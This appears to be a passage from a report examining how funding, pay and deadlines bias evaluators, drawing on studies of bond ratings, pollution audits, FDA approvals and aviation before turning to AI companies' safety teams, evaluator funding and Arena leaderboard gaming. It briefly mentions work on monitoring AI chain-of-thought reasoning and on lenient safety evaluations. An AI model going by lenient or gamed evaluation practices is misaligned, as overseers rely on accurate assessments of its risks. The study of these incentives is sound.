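A company that borrows by issuing bonds needs a credit rating, which is an agency's grade for how likely the company is to repay. A better grade lets it borrow at lower interest. In July 1974 Standard and Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its corporate bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its main competitor, Moody's, had made the same switch four years earlier.

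*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Using the same bonds removes the main weakness of the drug studies, because neither agency could look more generous just by rating safer companies. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

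Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five by a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year on a bond of about $51 million. They found higher ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers had weaker credit. If S&P had changed its methods in 1974 for an unrelated reason, some of the other ratings would probably have risen as well.

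This is good evidence that who pays affects the ratings, but it doesn't show which set of ratings was right. S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying. Fazeli (2020) argues in a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, that investors are not neutral either. He found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Some investors have to hold extra capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they gain if a high-interest bond also has a good rating.

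Defaults can show whether a rating was too generous. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings alone would suggest.

Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But that would still be true if the agencies had raised every rating by one category. Investors could have used the ratings to identify safer securities and still have badly underestimated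 the risk of all of them. Similarly, a safety evaluator could rank AI models in the right order but be too lenient with each one.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to undergo a yearly outside audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

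For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this type of audit. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the others to hire their own auditors as before.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. They also had staff from engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings. The staff made these "backchecks" unannounced, at the same spot in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that someone might check them, but not where.

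In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the normal spread of such readings. They then averaged the results into one score per auditor. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

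Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system to find out how honest ordinary audits were. The legal limit for particles in the air from a plant's boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In these backchecks, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. The backchecks also showed more very clean plants than the audits had. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure anything, even when the true reading would have pleased the client.

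Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. To check whether more honest auditors had volunteered for the new system, Duflo and colleagues compared how the same firms reported under each system, using the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked under both in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new system. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of the normal spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most.

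The experiment comes closer to establishing cause than any other evidence in this dispute, because it assigned plants to the new system at random. But the researchers changed several things at once: who picked the auditor, who paid, how much, who checked the work and eventually what the pay depended on. They had too few plants to test each change alone. They also think the changes depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would win business despite the backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor extra. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even a willing auditor would have to cut corners.

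Reported pollution jumped under the new system just as the accuracy bonus began, but did not jump under the old system. This is one hint that the bonus had an effect separate from the other parts of the new system, though its timing was not random and something else could have changed at the start of that year.

The Gujarat results can therefore support both sides of the argument about money. People who worry about the source of the money can point out that plants no longer paid their auditors, and the auditing school can point to the lottery and the backchecks. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if plants had kept paying the fees but lost the right to choose their auditors. The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed fund for AI evaluators would work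 in a similar way.

The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Under both systems, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, although the main results held up when the researchers adjusted for this.

Auditors in Gujarat distorted their findings more crudely than drug researchers or rating agencies seem to have done, possibly because their reports received less scrutiny. Doctors, journal editors and competitors read drug trials closely, and investors compare two agencies' ratings of the same bond. Gujarat's regulator thought audits were too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review, so auditors risked almost nothing by inventing numbers.

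### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Critics had long complained that it was too slow, and in 1992 Congress made a bargain with the agency and the drug industry. Companies would pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA would review most drugs within a set time. The limit was six months for a drug that met an urgent need and twelve months for a standard drug, cut to ten in 1997. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff. The fees depended on whether it met its deadlines, not on whether it approved a drug.

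*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Approvals clustered just before the agency's review deadlines. Under the six-month deadline for urgently needed drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and its chances fell steeply after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992. When Congress moved the deadline for standard drugs from twelve months to ten, the peak moved too.

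Carpenter had already studied what happened to such drugs afterwards, in a March 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* article with Zucker and Avorn. They reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a US drug label.

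The FDA replied that their data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. His corrected figures were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the other 226. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings can noticeably change the comparison.

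The later study covered more years and adjusted for differences between drugs, such as the disease they treat and the number of earlier drugs for it. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. The FDA's side disputed this result too. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reported that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had its own reputation to defend, but that does not make the criticism wrong.

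Another possible explanation is that drugs with difficult safety questions take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had reached the same stage before 1992, when there were no deadlines, and they found the same pattern. But any mistakes in the data would affect this comparison too. The evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs is much stronger than the evidence that they made the drugs less safe.

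Carpenter and colleagues offer an explanation close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's. Everyone can see at once when an agency misses a deadline, and a budget cut is certain to follow quickly, but a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does. They also suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when staff should be settling what the label says and how to manage a drug's risks. They accept that deadlines may still do more good than harm, because patients get new drugs sooner.

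### Challenger and the habit of accepting a fault

Schedule pressure can also weaken a review, even when nobody consciously rushes it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The morning was unusually cold, and rubber seals called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued that it would be too cold to launch. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers.

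In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers broke no rules and believed the launch was safe. She had first suspected something close to the obvious explanation, that they knowingly took a gamble to keep to the schedule, but rejected it after years of studying NASA's records and interviewing the people involved.

Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier shuttle flights. The design did not allow for any such damage, so engineers at first knew that something was wrong. They studied it, decided that enough safety margin remained and classed it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle kept coming back safely, which seemed to prove them right, and each new case of damage looked only slightly beyond what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a departure from their own standard so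 many times that it becomes the standard.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fault has a 5% chance of destroying the vehicle on each flight, there is still about a 60% chance that the first ten flights will all return safely. By then, most people would have stopped worrying about the fault.

In Vaughan's account, money and schedules had their effect long before that evening. Years of tight budgets and ambitious launch plans had led people at NASA to treat a known fault as something to manage rather than a reason to stop. The Thiokol engineers therefore had to prove that the cold was dangerous, and they lacked the data to do it. If she is right, easing the pressure in the last week would have helped little, and an outside reviewer who had not signed off on the earlier damage might have helped more.

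Vaughan studied one organisation, which she chose because its decision ended in disaster. Other organisations accept small faults for years without harm, often because the faults really are harmless. Her study explains how careful people can drift into danger, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### The 737 MAX and the price of simulator training

In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for its new 737 MAX. An unusual clause required Boeing to cut the price of every aircraft it delivered to Southwest by at least $1 million if the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided that pilots of the previous 737 needed simulator training to fly the new one, according to AirInsight. This could have cost Boeing up to $400 million, CBS News reported. Boeing therefore had a financial stake in the FAA's safety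 finding before anyone had flown the aircraft.

Boeing later equipped the MAX with MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. In 2016 an engineer watched a pilot struggle to keep control in a simulator and asked about MCAS activating repeatedly. Another employee questioned why it relied on a single sensor. Investigators for the US House Transportation Committee concluded that Boeing had dismissed such questions or failed to look into them properly. They also found that Boeing had avoided describing MCAS as a new function, because doing so could have led to closer scrutiny and simulator training. The FAA approved a redesign of MCAS and, within hours, agreed to Boeing's request to remove it from the pilots' manual.

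In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed after a failed sensor set off MCAS, an automated flight-control system, killing 346 people. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and had tried hard to cut costs and stay on schedule.

The FAA was supposed to catch such mistakes, but it let manufacturers do part of the certification work themselves. Good Morning America reported that critics called this a conflict of interest. House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

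The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) states that the investigation took 18 months and that the committee's majority staff wrote the report. The report is detailed but also political, and Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the system was broken while conceding that it could improve. It is also hard to say how much difference the Southwest contract made. Training pilots is expensive for any airline, so Boeing had good reason to avoid simulator training even without the clause. The contract is more useful as evidence of how much money depended on the FAA's answer.

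Deaths per passenger on US commercial flights fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. Critics of delegated certification have to explain this improvement, because manufacturers were helping to certify their own aircraft for much of that time. It fits the argument that companies can have a financial reason to be careful. A crash becomes public within hours, investigators usually find the cause, and airlines and passengers can take their business elsewhere. Congress still tightened the certification rules in December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes.

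### How far the comparison with AI holds

Gujarat's pollution auditors and the people who rechecked their work measured the same pollutants with the same methods against the same legal limit, so a large gap between their readings was hard to explain as honest error. AI evaluators have few measures like this, because their results depend heavily on how many attempts and which tools they allow the model. Two honest evaluators may therefore disagree, and we could learn little from comparing their reports about who had given in to pressure. Rechecking would work best for tests that can be repeated exactly, such as counting how often a model breaks into a practice network under fixed conditions.

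AI evaluations are easier to recheck than pollution audits in one respect. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so even an honest auditor's readings would not match the backcheck precisely. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of the model it gave the first evaluator, and a second evaluator could test that copy months later if given access.

The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because they feared the regulator, which had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. The FDA can keep a drug off the market. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so better rules for evaluators might make their reports more honest without changing what developers do. The findings on how payment affects evaluators apply to AI more readily than the findings on how evaluation affects companies' behaviour, since S&P's ratings rose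 when issuers began to pay for them, even though no regulator had to approve a bond's grade.

There are also far fewer AI evaluations to study than the thousands of trials available to Lundh and colleagues. Suppose half of all donor-funded AI evaluations were reassuring and developers' money raised this share to about 64%, as large an effect as sponsorship had on favourable drug results. By the usual formula, a researcher would need around 210 donor-funded and 210 developer-funded evaluations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI development offers nowhere near that many. Researchers could manage with fewer if two evaluators paid by different parties tested the same model, just as the two rating agencies rated the same bond.

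Mistakes in rating bonds, certifying aircraft and approving drugs eventually show up as defaults, crashes and enough harmed patients for doctors to notice. Some failures of AI models are just as visible, such as code that does not work or an attack on another company's computers. But an evaluator who wrongly concludes that a model could not help someone build a weapon may never find out, because few people will try and fewer will succeed. Evaluators therefore cannot check their judgments about such dangers against outcomes, as Mählmann checked ratings against defaults. Vaughan's warning applies even more strongly here. A developer that releases a model with a known fault and sees no accident may feel safer about the same fault in the next model.

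The effect of deadlines may be the hardest part of the comparison to test. Carpenter and colleagues knew when each drug review began and when it was due to end, so they could see which approvals came just before the deadline. AI companies set their own launch dates and can move them without telling anyone. Outsiders may learn how long a test took, but they seldom know whether it ended because the testers had finished or because the launch date had come.

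## Pay, careers and computing budgets inside AI companies

Employees of an AI company often know whether a test ended because the testers had finished or because the launch date had arrived. They also have some choice over which dangers to study and whether to tell anyone what they find. But the company pays their salaries, gives them shares, decides on their promotions and controls the computers they use for experiments. People disagree about how far these rewards change what researchers study and say.

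### What replaces publication

University scientists work for rewards too. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described these rewards in *Laboratory Life* (1979), after Latour spent about two years observing a biology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. A scientist spends a grant on equipment, uses the equipment to produce data and turns the data into papers. If colleagues find the papers reliable, the scientist gains a reputation that helps win the next grant. Latour and Woolgar called this the cycle of credibility. They thought scientists valued a reputation mainly for the research it would let them do next, much as a business values profit it can reinvest.

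At an AI company, managers rather than grant reviewers decide how many people and how much computing capacity a project gets, and they can judge unpublished work. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train a model can earn credit with an internal memo. Beating a rival also earns credit. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's researchers celebrated on the company's Slack in September 2026 when they believed their model had solved a famous mathematics problem, and that people inside the company saw this as a victory in a commercial race.

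A safety researcher's pay, career and computing budget depend on managers whose own success depends on the launch date. If she finds that a model needs another month of work, she disappoints them. Managers who were held responsible for accidents would welcome the finding more.

Publishing still helps researchers find jobs. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and later joined OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Employees who cannot publish have less to show other employers, so they depend more on their current employer's opinion of them.

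### What ethics staff told interviewers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Four of the 25 worked on machine learning without focusing on ethics. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They had approached more than 150 people for interviews, but many refused, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

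The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. One interviewee, called Sam in the study, remembered teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Another said no vice-president would defend an ethics team that got in the way of a launch. Things went better when product teams asked for advice early in design, which fits the view that commercial pressure limits testing most in the last weeks before a release.

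Companies judged staff by figures such as revenue and monthly users, but ethics staff had no comparable figure for their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict that the unmeasured work gets neglected. James, an intern, had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by limiting the feature that caused it, and he never saw anyone find such proof. Reorganisations made the work harder, because ethics staff relied on personal contacts to get anything done. James's team had three bosses during his three-month internship. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw nothing that would protect him.

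Some found ways around these obstacles. A doctoral student called Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This may work well for faults that customers would notice, but is less likely to work for harm to other people.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an earlier study by Rakova, Yang and colleagues, drew on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Eleven volunteered for such work, unpaid and outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

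Rakova and colleagues also found that most organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or regulators. Some employees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out. A few organisations had begun to review their systems before any scandal, and a few interviewees said their employers recognised and paid for the work.

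Both studies rely on what people said about their own jobs. Frustrated staff may have been more willing to talk, although non-disclosure agreements probably kept some of the most critical people away. Neither study compared companies that paid or promoted people differently, so they can't show how much of the trouble came from money and how much from the ordinary difficulty of changing a large organisation. Both dealt mainly with fairness and similar concerns, and their interviews took place before the leading developers' safety teams became as prominent as they are now. The finding about volunteers may no longer apply to those developers, which employ full-time safety staff, but launch dates and reorganisations still affect them.

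### How much a researcher can have riding on her employer

Employees at AI companies often receive a large part of their pay in equity. If they resign or are dismissed, they normally keep the shares they have earned by staying (vested shares) but usually lose the rest.

Suppose a researcher has $500,000 in savings and 50,000 vested shares, which the latest funding round valued at $40 each. Her shares are worth $2 million, or 80% of her wealth. If the price rises to $80 a share in the next round, her wealth rises from $2.5 million to $4.5 million. If it falls to $20 a share, her wealth falls to $1.5 million. The two outcomes differ by $3 million, or ten years' pay at $300,000 a year.

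Suppose she will get another 50,000 shares if she stays for two more years, and she is thinking of writing a critical report that would lower the company's value by 0.1%. At the current price, that fall would cost her $4,000 across all her shares. If the report also raised her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, it would cost her a further $100,000 on average, because she would lose the unvested shares if she were dismissed. One employee's work rarely changes a company's value much, so she may worry much more about what her managers think of her than about the share price. Her shares do give her one reason to speak up, because an accident that ruined the company would wipe out most of her wealth.

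Selling shares reduces her dependence on the company. Employees of a private company usually can't sell whenever they like, but the company may arrange a sale in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. If she sold half her vested shares at $40, the rest would make up 40% of her wealth instead of 80%, ignoring tax. But the company decides when to hold such a sale and who may take part, which gives it another source of power over her. A public listing reduces that power. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's listing until 2027, citing safety, so its staff will have to wait.

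### OpenAI's exit agreements and Coxon's resignation

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity if they didn't sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

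This episode is the clearest known case of an AI company attaching a financial penalty to criticism, but it doesn't show how many people kept quiet as a result. Some may have signed without having any criticism to make, and the agreement covered former employees, not those still running tests.

Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had been there four months, and staff had to stay for six before any of their stock vested, Mint reported. Mills (2026) put the forfeited shares in the headline of *Scoop*, an article for Axios. Coxon argued that giving them up made him more credible, because he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation by making its technology sound powerful.

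Jacob Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But he criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, so his warning could have cost him money unless it hurt Anthropic enough to help OpenAI. His financial interests therefore do not easily explain what he said.

The Free Press Journal noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had typically stayed for years and left after their shares vested. They may have waited for the money before speaking out, or they may have taken years to become worried, by which time their shares would have vested anyway. Comparing resignations just before and just after vesting dates could separate these explanations, much as Carpenter and colleagues studied drug approvals around deadlines. If critical resignations were rare just before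 vesting and clustered just after it, vesting would probably be affecting when people leave. Even then, it might only delay criticism, since a critic who waits two months eventually says the same thing.

### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing capacity

Even a safety researcher who can choose any topic needs computing capacity that the company could otherwise use for its next product or rent to customers.

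In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by that date, spread over four years. The promise did not cover capacity OpenAI acquired later, so the team's share of the total could shrink as the company grew. For example, if a company with 100,000 chips reserves 20,000 for safety research and has a million chips four years later, those 20,000 make up only 2% of the total.

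The team apparently did not receive even that. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling for computing capacity and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing capacity and that it had never received close to 20%. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the team received.

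Later that year OpenAI closed a second team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of very capable AI. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified about the closure in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that while she worked there, the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). At the end of 2024, she learned that OpenAI would dissolve her team. Members could look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left.

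OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether developing AI required enormous computing power of the kind OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products did, but said OpenAI did not necessarily need it to achieve its mission. OpenAI's implied argument is that a developer without commercial income could not afford the computers that advanced research needs, including safety research. Even if that is true, safety researchers may still get a smaller share of the computing power than they would at an employer with no products to sell.

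Musk's side called Campbell as a witness. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict did not settle whether closing the teams had weakened safety work. Moving safety staff into product teams can bring them closer to decision-makers, which may be better than leaving them in a separate team that nobody consults. But the staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed lost contacts and knowledge every time a company reorganised, and Campbell's account suggests that some of the work stopped.

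### Who decides what researchers may publish

An AI company can also stop its researchers from publishing what they find. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back strategically important ones on generative AI for six months. Former researchers told the newspaper the company was especially reluctant to release papers that gave away useful innovations or made its Gemini model look worse than rival models. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to research and that the new policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish.

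Withholding a comparison in which Gemini does badly is selective reporting, whereas withholding an innovation protects the company's lead without misleading outsiders about how safe a model is. Delays may also affect what people study, because a researcher who wants to publish this year will avoid topics that need months of approval.

OpenAI has faced similar complaints. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team and later launched the auditing institute AVERI, said when he left in October 2024 that he had come to find the limits on what he could publish too much. He also thought some limits were reasonable for a company, and had helped write OpenAI's. In December 2025 Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left after telling colleagues that OpenAI's economic researchers were under pressure to produce advocacy. People familiar with the team said OpenAI had become more reluctant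 to publish work on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

These reports rely heavily on former employees, and outsiders can't count the papers a company never released. A company could respond to them by publishing how many papers its reviewers delayed or refused, and why, without revealing the papers' contents.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

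OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been urging AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not read.

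OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, Hindustan Times reported. Its investigators examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. The three deny sharing confidential information with any outsider, and Greenblatt, who worked on the METR inquiry, denies leaking anything to the press. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access.

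Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for raising concerns about safety. He said a manager told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his answer that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It also said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but gave no details.

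Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who used Signal in the same way but had not campaigned on safety. Korbak says disappearing messages are a normal precaution in Silicon Valley, so there should be many such employees. OpenAI says that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. If OpenAI tolerated similar conduct by others, the researchers' explanation would be much more likely.

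The dismissals may discourage other staff, whatever the reason for them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar argument in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. As long as OpenAI keeps the details private, employees can't tell what is prohibited and may avoid even what is allowed. Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI may have good legal reasons for its silence.

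### Employees who speak out anyway

Many people at AI companies criticise their employers in public, so pay and careers don't silence staff completely. Before her dismissal, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading AI companies, which would put their total staff at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

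The signatories accepted some financial risk, because a slowdown would probably make their shares less valuable for a time. But the risk was limited, because the government would presumably slow their employers' rivals too, so no company would fall behind, and a manager can't easily punish one signatory among more than a thousand. The figures don't show how many of the other 90% or so disagreed with the petition, never saw it or were afraid to sign.

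Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, took a more personal risk by replying publicly to Coxon's resignation that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times. Coxon left his shares behind. Hubinger's colleague Drake Thomas said he would sacrifice his own for a slightly better chance of survival, but nobody has tested that offer.

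All of these people were speaking about AI in general. Hubinger could say that it might kill everyone without disclosing an unpublished test result or how a model works. Balesni had publicly made the same estimate while he worked at OpenAI, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but glad that it let him say so. OpenAI tolerated those remarks, at least for a time, and later dismissed both men over their handling of specific information. Staff may therefore be fairly free to say that AI is dangerous, but much less free to say that a particular model had a fault or missed a test.

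Companies can give staff a permitted way to share such details. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR's staff work inside the company and said its own employees should share information with them, except in categories such as model designs, Hindustan Times reported. An Anthropic employee who thinks a launch has skipped a test can now tell someone outside the company without breaking its rules. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed asked it to state just as clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

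## Who runs and pays for capability evaluations, and whether results are skewed

Outsiders learn how a new model was tested mainly from its system card, and the developer runs most of those tests itself. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. The developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations, and others ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

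There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in several developers' cards. They sometimes receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private evaluators, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute among government agencies.

Their money also comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. The ICML paper found significantly more concentration than chance would produce. For comparison, if 30 grants came from ten funders at random, one or two of the funders would probably have made five or more. If this small group of funders shares a mistaken idea of which dangers matter, many evaluators may adopt it too.

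The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses secret payments. It also leaves out outside tests that developers chose not to cite in their system cards. The 68% gives an afternoon's test the same weight as a three-month study, so it is a poor guide to how much of the work developers do themselves.

Developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, but they also know those models best. Most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as "additional evidence" for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

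### Publishing the best of 27 scores

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. Journalists and AI companies follow the ranking closely, so a high rank is valuable to a developer looking for customers or investors.

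*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Arena let a few large developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model, then publish the best score and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

Suppose all 27 versions have a true score of 1,200, but luck in the voting gives each measured score a standard deviation of ten points, as it would with about 1,200 votes per version. Most versions will score between 1,190 and 1,210, but the highest score will on average be 1,220, two standard deviations above the true one. A developer that publishes only this score overstates its model by 20 points, even though every vote was genuine.

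The versions may also differ in quality, in which case picking the best one is ordinary product development. If their true quality varies by ten points as well, the top version will score about 28 points above the average, and roughly half of that lead will be luck.

Arena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. This answer disappointed Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, because a developer could still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest. Arena would then be encouraging developers to game its leaderboard.

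The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation showed a gain of 100 points from testing 20 versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal of that simulation, puts the gain at about a tenth of that and objects that the result depends entirely on the spread in scores the researchers assumed. The objection is sound, because with 20 equally good versions, a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 54 points, while a standard deviation of five points gives a gain of only nine. But even a gain of ten points could change which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

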